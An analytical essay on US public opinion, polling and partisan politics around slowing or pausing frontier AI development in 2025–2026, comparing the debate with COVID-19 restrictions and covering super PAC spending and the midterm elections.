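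Alexander also names people who gave up money or status to speak. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, which could have cost him about $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 and probably gave up millions too. Yann LeCun, who also shared the Turing Award, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he is not worried. If anything, these cases suggest that money gives people a reason to play down the danger.

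He also argues that company leaders were worried about AI before they had anything to sell. Amodei debated the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, according to a 62-page record of the discussion. This was two years before OpenAI existed, and he did not work in technology at the time. In a 2017 interview, when he worked at OpenAI, he said he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety and hoped they could cooperate. His 2026 call for a coordinated slowdown is consistent with those views.

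Alexander argues convincingly that the worry is sincere, but sincere people can still benefit from what they propose, as Gavin Baker pointed out about Amodei. Someone who learned that Amodei had feared superintelligence since 2013 might also ask why he went on to build a company that is racing towards it. Company leaders usually answer that less careful people would otherwise get there first, an argument that also justifies their business.

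Independent researchers don't have this problem, so they are probably better placed to ask for restrictions. But most people will still hear the warnings mainly from chief executives, because journalists quote the heads of famous companies more than they quote academics. Anyone who agrees with Andrew Sharp that AI experts deserve little deference may not be persuaded by a poll of 1,580 of them.

### Saying how uncertain the danger is

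A researcher who wants the public to act on an uncertain danger might be tempted to leave out the uncertainty, and officials sometimes did something similar during the pandemic. In late February 2020 the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told Americans to stop buying masks, saying that they did not protect the general public and that health workers needed them. Five weeks later the government recommended masks for everyone. The evidence had changed somewhat, but officials had also worried about running out. They would have had less to take back if they had only asked people to leave the masks for hospitals.

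Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues tested the effects of openness in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (2021). In experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, some people read a vague, reassuring message about a vaccine, and others read a message that disclosed specific good or bad features. Disclosing the bad features made people less willing to get vaccinated but increased their trust in the health authorities. The vague message did not make people more willing to get vaccinated, and it led to lower trust and more belief in conspiracy theories.

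People who doubted the vaccines also complained about vagueness. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, almost 35% of 763 people hesitant about COVID-19 vaccination said what scientists and politicians told them had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those, 91% blamed messages they could not understand, and 61% felt key information was missing, such as the vaccine's harms and how uncertain its effects were. Some may have found these reasons after making up their minds, so the experiments are stronger evidence.

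For someone who recommends an AI pause, the equivalents of side effects are the pause's drawbacks and the chance that it will turn out to be unnecessary. A researcher who puts the risk of disaster at 10% would have to say openly that there will probably be no disaster even without a pause. If Petersen's results apply to AI, this openness would lose some support at first. But it would also protect the researcher's reputation if no disaster happened, whereas someone who had predicted one with certainty would look foolish.

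Being open about AI's risks is harder than being open about a vaccine's. *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects* describes the risks of vaccination as "well-defined (if small)". Researchers can count a vaccine's side effects in trials, but no trial can measure the chance that AI causes human extinction. Hinton has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 50%, while Kokotajlo puts it at about 80%. These are personal judgements, and an honest researcher would have to say so. Listeners might respect the honesty, or they might decide that experts whose estimates differ this much don't know enough to justify a pause.

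Researchers can be more exact about what they have measured by reporting what a model did in a test, how often it did it, and which result would make them less worried. They can also say who pays them. Such a warning would be less dramatic than a forecast of extinction, and some voters might ignore it, but people who trust neither scientists nor AI companies could ask another laboratory to check the results.

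## Public support for slowing AI when the costs are named

Most Americans want AI development to slow down, and people can want this even if they distrust AI researchers. Polls in 2025 and 2026 repeatedly found that supporters of restraint far outnumbered opponents. But pollsters seldom mention the downsides of restraint. Pandemic restrictions also had broad support before people had experienced their downsides.

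### Answers to questions that name no cost

AP-NORC, a polling centre run jointly by the Associated Press and a University of Chicago research organisation, interviewed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say "too quickly" (76% versus 54%).

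AP-NORC (2026) gives a margin of error of 4.3 points for the 1,066 Democrats and 4.7 points for the 669 Republicans, including people who lean towards either party. The 22-point gap is much too large to be sampling error. The Republican majority is less certain, because the true figure could be just under 50%.

About eight in ten adults, with similar shares in both parties, said keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. But this goal is vague enough that someone who wants to halt all frontier training and someone who only wants every model to have an off switch could both support it.

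Republicans and Democrats also tend to think the government has done too little to regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* describes a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, in which 65% said the government had done too little, 26% said about the right amount and 8% said too much. Even among people who expected AI to be very good for the country, 43% said too little.

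In a six-day Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters that ended on October 5, 80% of Democratic voters and 61% of Republican voters wanted stricter regulation, according to 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. In the same poll, 62% worried that AI could escape control and endanger humanity's future, while 84% thought it threatened American workers. A restriction that voters expected to protect jobs could therefore draw support from people who don't think about extinction.

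The largest majorities in polls are the weakest evidence of what people would put up with. Gallup found in 2025 that 97% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and security, but only 54% said the government should write rules for the companies, and 53% favored companies agreeing on shared rules among themselves.

Wanting AI to slow down is also different from wanting the government to slow it. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025, those under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to favour a slower pace. The age pattern reversed in May 2026, when Fox asked 1,002 voters whether regulation should prioritise protecting the public or promoting innovation. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 80% of all voters chose protecting the public,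 but the share was 66% among those under 30 and 88% among those over 65.

### Support for a pause

Between July 30 and August 4, 2025, the polling company Verasight told 1,509 adults that some experts wanted a "temporary pause" in the development of AI able to do most tasks better than people, to last until the rules were stricter, and asked whether they favoured the idea. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 36% strongly favoured it, 31% somewhat favoured it, 16% opposed it and 17% were not sure.

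The wording makes a pause appealing. It mentions experts who support one but none who object, and it calls the pause temporary without specifying how long Congress might take to pass the regulations. It also describes what the systems could do to people's jobs but not how they could help patients or businesses.

Two other surveys got similar results, though both came from organisations with a point of view. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate halt to advanced AI until it was proven safe. In September 2026 the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, to pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had set rules and to permanently ban superintelligence.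 Common Dreams reported that 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it.

Support for a pause was therefore about the same in August 2025 as it was 13 months later. Data for Progress published its results a day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so it had presumably finished its interviews before his warning became national news. Americans seem to have favoured a pause before the alarm of September 2026, which counts against the prediction that support will fade as the public becomes less afraid. However, their support has not been tested by an actual pause.

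Later that month, Reuters/Ipsos asked 1,277 adults whether slowing AI development would be good or bad, and only 55% said it would be good (Lange, 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). That support looks much weaker than in a poll a week later, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). It offered four options for what AI companies should do, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down.

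Most of the difference comes from people without an opinion. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 13% said a slowdown would be bad and 32% were unsure or did not answer. Among those who took a side, 81% thought slowing down would be good, which is close to Quinnipiac's total of 77%. But the undecided third matters politically, because people without a settled view may be the easiest to persuade once companies and politicians begin to argue about costs.

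Changes in wording that don't mention a cost seem to affect support less. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked more than 2,400 American adults about a pause on AI research and estimated that 51% of the public supported it and 25% opposed it. YouGov had recently found 58% to 61% in favour using several other wordings. Rethink Priorities' researchers thought their more neutral question might explain the difference of seven to ten points.

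### When the price is falling behind China

Pollsters most often name losing ground to China as the cost, and the results depend on whether people have to accept that loss or can hope to avoid it. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to AI, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Reuters/Ipsos got a similar result in September 2026, when 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and 23% said to stay ahead of the rest of the world.

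Neither question stated that the careful approach would put the United States behind, so a voter could choose safety and assume that American companies would keep their lead. Many people seem to want both safety and the lead. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that in the Quinnipiac poll of 1,202 adults, 81% said safety should come before innovation and 69% said it was important to stay ahead of China. At least half of respondents must have agreed with both, and Claims Journal points out that the results do not show which they would give up.

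Politico's September 2026 poll came closer to making people choose. In it, 63% said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk, according to *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026). Some of those who opposed slowing down probably think the chance is small. Others may think that slowing down would only let China build the dangerous system first, leaving the United States behind but no safer.

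The same poll, of more than 2,000 adults, also suggests that support for a pause falls when people hear a reason to continue. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 48% said AI was now advanced enough to justify pausing development, while others said companies should keep building powerful AI because of its potential benefits. The 48% is about 20 points lower than Verasight and Data for Progress found. The three pollsters used different samples and described different pauses, so naming the benefits may account for only part of the difference.

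The stated drawbacks of a pause seemed to matter more to Trump voters than to those who backed his Democratic opponent, Kamala Harris. Harris voters preferred pausing to continuing by 58% to 28%, while Trump voters were almost evenly divided, at 44% to 40%. The two groups differed less about the danger. 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and about 17% of each group was almost certain that it could.

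During the pandemic, by contrast, the parties disagreed about how dangerous the virus was. Opponents of an AI pause can concede to Republicans that AI is dangerous and argue that a Chinese lead would be the most dangerous outcome. AP-NORC results suggest that Republicans would be receptive. According to Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), they were more likely than Democrats to put a high priority on economic growth and on competing with countries like China.

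A treaty that also bound China would remove much of this objection, but many Republicans may dislike it. In the May 2026 Fox News poll, 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats chose coordination, and six in ten Republicans chose independence. Fox did not ask about a deal to stop both Chinese and American laboratories, which some Republicans might favor.

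### Costs closer to home

When pollsters name a drawback other than China, it is usually slower AI progress. Quinnipiac asked whether companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI development, and 86% said yes, while 9% said no. In a 2025 Axios Harris poll covered in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*, 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower. These majorities are less impressive given that most Americans think AI is moving too fast and see slower progress as part of the appeal.

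Other surveys make people choose between policies. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), based on a June poll by a group that campaigns for AI regulation, found that voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative it offered. The option of no regulation lost every comparison. These rankings are useful to a politician deciding which bill to introduce, but a voter can rank mandatory standards first and still resent the burdens they impose.

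Polling on a 2024 California bill gives a rougher idea of how support changes when opponents name the costs. The bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to test them for severe dangers and be able to shut them down. The AI Policy Institute polled Californians three times that summer and found between 59% and 70% in favour. The state's Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, told respondents in its own poll that small start-ups could face fines of tens of millions of dollars and that companies might take jobs out of California. In that poll, 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

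The Chamber's question was unfair, because the bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which few small start-ups could afford. The comparison was also not an experiment, because the polls reached different people. Still, a drop of at least 31 points shows how easily support for AI rules can fall among people who have thought little about them. Opponents of a pause could also describe it unfairly. But voters in a real campaign would hear from both sides, so support would probably fall between the two groups' figures.

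A better test would randomly assign people to two groups of one thousand. One group could hear only that the government would stop frontier training for two years, while the other could also hear that the pause would reduce their retirement savings by 10%. If support were more than about five points lower in the second group, the difference would probably not be due to chance. No published experiment seems to have tested support for an AI pause when people are told it would cause a lasting personal loss like this, or the loss of a model they use at work. The polls described here don't show how such losses would affect support, because none of them asked people what they themselves would give up.

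Polls on other subjects suggest that support for a policy depends heavily on what people would have to give up. In January 2019 KFF, a health policy organisation, found that 56% of Americans favoured a single government health insurance plan. Only 37% did if most people would pay more in taxes, and 26% if some patients would wait longer for treatment. In a 2018 AP-NORC survey, 57% of Americans said they would pay an extra $1 a month on their electricity bill to fight climate change, and 23% said they would pay $40.

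A fall as large as the one over taxes would reduce Verasight's 67% support for a temporary pause to 48%. This is only an illustration, because almost every American uses and pays for health care, while many would have no identifiable loss from an AI pause unless it caused a market crash.

### Data centres, where restraint may save money

Americans can already see the drawbacks of data centres, so their opinions about them are less hypothetical. UMass Poll surveyed 1,000 people for *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) and found that 65% opposed a data centre in their community and 11% supported one. Opponents cited natural resources, local disruption, utility bills, and distrust of AI and the industry. Quinnipiac found 72% opposed in September 2026, up from 65% in March.

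The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* reports less opposition, with 49% against new data centres in their area, 21% for them and 30% choosing "neither". About a quarter chose "neither" in the UMass poll. The surveys took place at different times, and opposition seems to have grown during 2026.

Lockdowns burdened most people, whereas stopping a data centre mainly burdens the company that loses its project. Most people did not want the building and hope for lower bills without it. Strong support for moratoriums therefore shows that people will back a restriction that serves their interests, but it is weak evidence of whether they would back one that hurt them.

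Some Republicans also seem to oppose data centres near them without wanting to restrict construction elsewhere. In the UMass poll, Republicans opposed a local data centre by 52% to 18%, and even the strongest supporters of Trump's political movement opposed one by 42% to 25%. But in the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, only 43% of Republican voters supported limits on data centre construction, compared with 69% of Democrats.

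### What approval in a poll is worth

People can tell a pollster that AI should slow down without having to attend a meeting, pay more tax or vote against a candidate they favour. Many also agree with a proposal because it sounds sensible and the interviewer has just described it. Polls therefore exaggerate support for almost any policy, including restrictions on AI.

Approval also has little political force if people care more about other things. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reports that 71% of voters would rather support candidates who want stricter AI guardrails. But a voter can prefer such candidates and still choose one because of inflation or abortion. Even Daniel Kokotajlo told Reuters that AI was not most Americans' top issue, and that it should not be. Weak opinions could also help a pause last, because few voters would campaign to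 end it, though AI companies would.

Votes on other policies show that approval can disappear by election day. In 2016 and 2018, voters in Washington State rejected two proposals to put a price on carbon emissions, even though the state leans Democratic and national polls usually found majorities for taxing companies' emissions. Both proposals won less than 44% of the vote, after opponents had spent months explaining what would happen to petrol and energy prices. In the 2026 ballot measures on data centres, people voted much as they had told pollsters they would, but those measures promised to spare voters a cost rather than impose one as the carbon proposals did.

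Polls can also include fake respondents and people who lie about who they are. In a 2026 study of online surveys that anyone can join, Pew Research Center deliberately let everyone through, and nearly half of the completed interviews failed at least one check for signs of misrepresentation. Survey companies normally turn such people away, though some probably get past the checks. Fake answers cannot explain the general pattern, because AP-NORC, which recruits its panel at random, also found that most adults thought AI was moving too fast. But they are a reason to ignore differences of a few points between online polls.

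People may sincerely support an AI pause and later resent it, because imagining a burden is different from bearing it. A poll taken beforehand can show whether a government could begin a pause with public support. To learn whether that support would last, pollsters would have to question the same people again after they had begun to bear the burden.

### Whom people trust to handle AI

Supporters of AI rules disagree about who should make them, and a pause would need someone to run it. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, 28% of voters wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% wanted state governments, 24% wanted Congress and 11% wanted the president. In May 2026, 54% said the industry should have a great deal of responsibility for addressing AI regulation, and 51% said the same of the federal government.

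This is hard to reconcile with Quinnipiac's finding that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Some voters may have meant that companies should be held responsible for what they build, not that they should write their own rules. Others may trust politicians even less. Support for a pause is uncertain among voters who want one but have no confidence in anyone who could impose it.

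Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither to do a good job. NBC News found similar doubts about both parties in March, according to The Washington Times (2026). Other pollsters disagree about which party is ahead. A New York Times/Siena poll in September gave Republicans a small advantage (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). A week later, a Rasmussen Reports poll gave Democrats a significant one (*Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*). Since reputable polls taken so close together gave opposite results, many voters have probably not decided which party they trust more on AI.

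The public's view of Trump's record on AI is clearer. AP-NORC found that 31% of adults approved of how he was handling AI and 67% disapproved. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57% of voters, including a third of Republicans, said his administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough, and 54% said the same of Congress. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports that most voters in the poll also wanted the government to write new rules, so many of those who want rules think the officials who would write them take the risks too lightly.

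Trust also depends on who holds office. Pew surveys in 2025 found that Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to be more concerned than excited about AI, at 50% and 51%. But 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. If a Democrat won the presidency in 2028, those trust figures could easily reverse. A pause that began under one president could then lose the trust of that president's supporters under a successor from the other party, even if its rules stayed the same.

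### How far apart the parties are

The table compares Democrats and Republicans on seven positions. The Politico poll's figures are for people who voted for Harris or Trump in 2024.

| Position | Reported by | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports limits on building data centres, October 2026 | 商傳媒 | 69% | 43% | 26 points |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI, February–March 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 77% | 53% | 24 points |
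| AI is developing too quickly, September 2026 | Labow | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| Supports stricter regulation of AI, October 2026 | 商傳媒 | 80% | 61% | 19 points |
| AI is advanced enough to pause development, September 2026 | Landymore | 58% | 44% | 14 points |
| Supports the Sanders–Casar pause, September 2026 | Common Dreams | 72% | 63% | 9 points |
| Protecting the public matters more than innovation, May 2026 | Balara | 83% | 77% | 6 points |

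The parties differ less over a pause than over regulation or data centres, although a pause would be more drastic. Republicans have spent decades hearing their leaders criticise regulation, so the word itself may put some of them off. They have heard much less about AI pauses. If this unfamiliarity explains the smaller gap, the gap could grow as politicians take sides.

These gaps resemble the one in late March 2020, when Democrats were about 20 points more likely than Republicans to support closing most businesses. By early May, the parties were 57 points apart over reopening the economy. Agreement on AI has already lasted longer than agreement on lockdowns did, but it has been tested less because governments have asked very little of the public.

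The Annenberg survey suggests that party loyalty could widen the gap. When the same respondents were asked whether Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap was the smallest for any issue in the survey, and 24% of all respondents thought the two would have done about the same job. Still, it was far wider than the 24-point gap over whether the government had done too little. A question about Harris and Trump invites people to express their party loyalty, so the comparison cannot show how much a leader's endorsement would change opinions of a pause. But if Americans came to see a pause as one party's project, a question about it would become more like the question about Harris and Trump.

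## How American parties are dividing over AI

In spring 2020, Republican and Democratic views of the pandemic restrictions diverged within about two months, probably in large part because of what party leaders said. On AI, American leaders began to take sides in earnest in September 2026. President Trump called fear of AI a Democratic hoax, and Democratic candidates attacked Republicans for their ties to the technology industry. But many Republican politicians publicly disagreed with Trump, and by November he had partly changed his position.

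### A resignation, an essay and a "hoax"

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on Tuesday, September 8. He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, the last four months at Anthropic. On X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts reached 100 million people within two days, according to the Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Two researchers still at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with him about the danger.

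By that Friday, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action, Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. But neither party's position was clear. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress, while Nathaniel Moran, the Republican co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, asked for prudence because "we need AI to flourish". Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, planned only a narrow bill on data centres. Many Democrats talked about acting in 2027 if they won the election, but one senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong."

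Within a week of Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay arguing that AI was advancing at an unsafe pace (Foster, 2026, *AI leaders call for a slowdown*). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns a frontier AI company, endorsed developing the means to pace AI. Musk's support could have carried weight with Republicans, since he spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump in 2024. But Musk had also said that the reaction to Coxon looked like a "psy op" prepared long in advance (Ough, 2026, *Welcome to the AI doom wars*).

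On Monday, September 14, Trump posted that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX". Boudreaux (2026), in *Trump bashes AI regulations as rift in Congress widens*, reported that he also berated the idea of AI guardrails and that some Republicans in Congress were following his lead. That Saturday he blamed the other party, listing the "destruction" of AI alongside his two impeachments among the hoaxes he accused the "Radical Left" of inventing (Stan, 2026, *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*).

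This closely resembled a party cue from the start of the pandemic. On February 28, 2020, Trump accused Democrats of politicising the coronavirus and called it "their new hoax". He later said he had meant their criticism of him, not the virus. In both cases, his supporters could conclude that anyone who sounded worried was helping the Democrats.

Republican politicians did not unite behind Trump's message on AI, however. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said that data centre companies had dug their own grave. Stan also notes that Trump's claim was a poor fit for his own voters, because nearly half of Republicans in a poll that week opposed building data centres.

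### The campaign against AI safety advocates

In the weeks after Coxon resigned, many accounts on X began attacking the people who warn about AI. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) argues that people with links to the AI industry drove much of this. Johnston wrote it for Model Republic, a publication of the Midas Project, a watchdog group he founded to pressure AI companies. He calls the attacks a backlash, although no new restriction had provoked them and they were an attempt to prevent one.

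Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts promoting the criticism. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. Some critics applied the label "doomer cult" to effective altruism, a charitable movement that has funded much of the research on AI risk. Others linked AI safety to the "woke left", criticised the model-testing organisation METR, or said that existing liability law made new rules unnecessary. All nine lines of attack had been around for some time but became much more common immediately after Coxon's resignation.

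Many of the most active accounts had ties to the industry, its political groups or the White House. They included the *All-In* podcast, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Leading the Future, a campaign group that the firm's founders help to fund. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism". But Johnston also found many posts from people with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who think safety warnings are marketing for AI companies.

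The analysis shows that people with a financial interest in avoiding regulation took a large part in the campaign, but it can't show that they caused it. Johnston looked for accounts that were already promoting the criticism, so his sample can't be used to estimate what share of the criticism came from the industry. The timing doesn't settle the question either, because a coordinated campaign and thousands of independent reactions to the same news would both have produced a surge that week. And someone whose employer funds a political group may attack AI safety advocates out of conviction.

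His opponents make almost the same accusation against AI safety groups. Parker Thayer, a researcher of political funding, found that accounts belonging to "AI doomers" spread Coxon's posts in the first minutes after they appeared. Ough reports that Thayer traced these people to overlapping networks of funders, including Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype. Both have invested in Anthropic. Thayer also found it suspicious that Coxon spoke out just as Bernie Sanders was about to propose a ban on superintelligence.

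Johnston accepts that AI safety groups are well funded and deserve scepticism. Both investigations found connections between funding and messaging, but neither showed that anyone was told what to say.

In November, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported that companies or political groups had probably paid more than 80 influencers over more than a year to share articles favourable to the AI industry, including some that attacked "AI doomers". Most of the posts did not say they were advertisements. One that did named Build American AI, a group connected to Andreessen Horowitz's founders and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The campaigns make it harder to believe that the surge of criticism after Coxon's resignation was entirely spontaneous, but they began long before September and do not prove that anyone paid for it.

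Some of the critics' arguments deserve an answer on their merits, no matter who paid to spread them. For example, Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is leading to decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands.

Other critics draw on grievances that grew during the pandemic. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares AI safety to the "censorship industry", its name for the researchers and officials who pressed social media companies to remove false or harmful posts. Many conservatives remember that effort mainly for the removal of posts about COVID-19. The article says some of the same people have moved from one field to the other, and objects to METR's work with the research organisation RAND Corporation, which gets more than half of its money from the federal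 government. *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm* (Dragu, 2026), published in the right-wing magazine *The New American*, asks whether the warnings about AI are an excuse for global control. Like Gary Bauer's column comparing the AI alarm to COVID-19, these articles give readers a reason to oppose AI rules before any rule has affected them.

### Trump accepts some guardrails

Trump's position softened in October, about a month after he called the fear of AI taking over a hoax. He announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, which used its first meeting to commission a report on AI risks, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and loss of human control over models (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). It also asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to set up a way to report AI incidents.

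In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On November 19, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. A Republican in Congress could quote him to argue for or against a modest safety bill.

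Mixed messages from Trump did not prevent polarization in 2020. He issued the federal guidelines that asked people to stay at home, then encouraged protests against governors who required it. In July he posted a photograph of himself in a mask and suggested that wearing one was patriotic, but his supporters had already heard months of mockery and doubt about masks, and the partisan gap in mask-wearing persisted and later grew. On AI, he changed his tone within weeks, before the government had asked the public to give anything up, so his earlier message may have had less time to influence his supporters.

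### Money and the midterms

AI companies and their critics spent heavily on the midterm elections, mostly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums. In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) puts the total for AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million, while another tracker counted $79 million. Of Gage's total, $27.9 million came from groups that want light regulation and $44.4 million from groups that want stricter rules or campaign against the industry's influence.

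The two largest networks, Leading the Future and Public First, both tried to avoid aligning with one party. Each has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans. Leading the Future, whose biggest donors include Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and the Brockmans, wants a single, light set of national rules that would override state laws. Public First, which received $40 million from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. In July, its non-profit arm also launched a $15 million project to increase conservative support for AI safeguards, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

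The most expensive fight between the industry-funded group Leading the Future and its opponent Public First was in a Democratic primary in June for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had helped write the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's spending may have helped elect another of its critics.

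In Florida's 25th district, the industry's network backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won, and Public First backed his Republican opponent. But in the most prominent Senate race, the split over AI followed party lines. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the race.

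Democratic candidates made the technology industry a partisan issue in their advertising. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which campaigns used messages about holding technology companies accountable, compared with two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. It cites estimates that the advertising cost $60 million. Most of the advertisements linked technology companies and data centres to the cost of living or corruption in Washington. Some candidates warned about the dangers of AI itself or called for pauses on data centres.

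Tech Oversight campaigns for tougher rules on technology companies and wants Democrats to keep using the message, so it has a reason to make the message look successful. Still, the advertisements were party cues whether or not they won votes. A Republican who saw one would have heard that Republican politicians were beholden to AI companies. That might make the viewer suspicious of the companies, or make criticism of them sound like something Democrats say.

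In mid-September, *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified* (Wilkins, 2026) had argued that neither party was willing to take advantage of the public's mistrust of AI companies. The advertisements are evidence against this, though Wilkins may still be right about policy, since it is easier to attack an opponent's donors than to vote for a law those donors dislike.

Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats and won control of Congress in the 2026 midterms. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger about data centres with helping to decide some important races. The Democrats whom Public First backed won, but most of the Republicans it backed lost. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, two groups that set out to make the industry's money a political liability, together opposed ten candidates, nine of them Republicans, and all ten lost. Gage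 warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the general swing in such a good year for Democrats.

Republicans could draw no clear lesson from the results. Those who took the industry's money often lost, and so did most of those the safety network supported. The defeats also left the next Congress with fewer Republicans who had campaigned with help from AI safety groups and would have been the most natural partners for Democrats who want new rules. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million to spend and says it is aiming for 2028.

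### Opponents of pandemic rules who want limits on AI

Some of the best-known opponents of COVID-19 rules have been among the Republicans most critical of AI companies. Other opponents of the rules attack AI safety advocates, and Elon Musk has to some extent criticized both groups.

| Person | On COVID-19 rules | On AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ron DeSantis, governor of Florida | Banned vaccine passports and school mask mandates in 2021 | Proposed state rules on chatbots and data centres in December 2025 |
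| Josh Hawley, senator from Missouri | Voted in December 2021 to overturn the vaccinate-or-test rule for large employers | Co-wrote a 2025 bill to require federal testing of advanced models before release |
| Steve Bannon, former Trump strategist | Attacked health officials and vaccine mandates on his podcast | Joined Bernie Sanders in September 2026 in saying that Washington was too slow to restrain AI |
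| Greg Abbott, governor of Texas | Banned local mask mandates, then employers' vaccination mandates, in 2021 | Blamed data centre companies for their own unpopularity |
| Elon Musk, businessman | Called stay-at-home orders "fascist" and reopened a Tesla factory in defiance of one | Endorsed pacing, but suspected a "psy op" behind the alarm |
| Mike Adams, health blogger | Campaigned against COVID-19 vaccines and lockdowns | Posted heavily against AI safety advocates |

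Bannon's position is the most striking because he broke with Trump, the president he had served. He and Sanders both appeared at the Pro-Human Assembly in mid-September, according to *What did a progressive and a MAGA warrior make of Bernie* (Crilly, 2026). *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* (Barrett, 2026) describes both men as seeing unchecked AI as dangerous. They appeared a day or so after Trump's first "hoax" post, so Bannon's followers heard opposite messages from two leaders they trusted.

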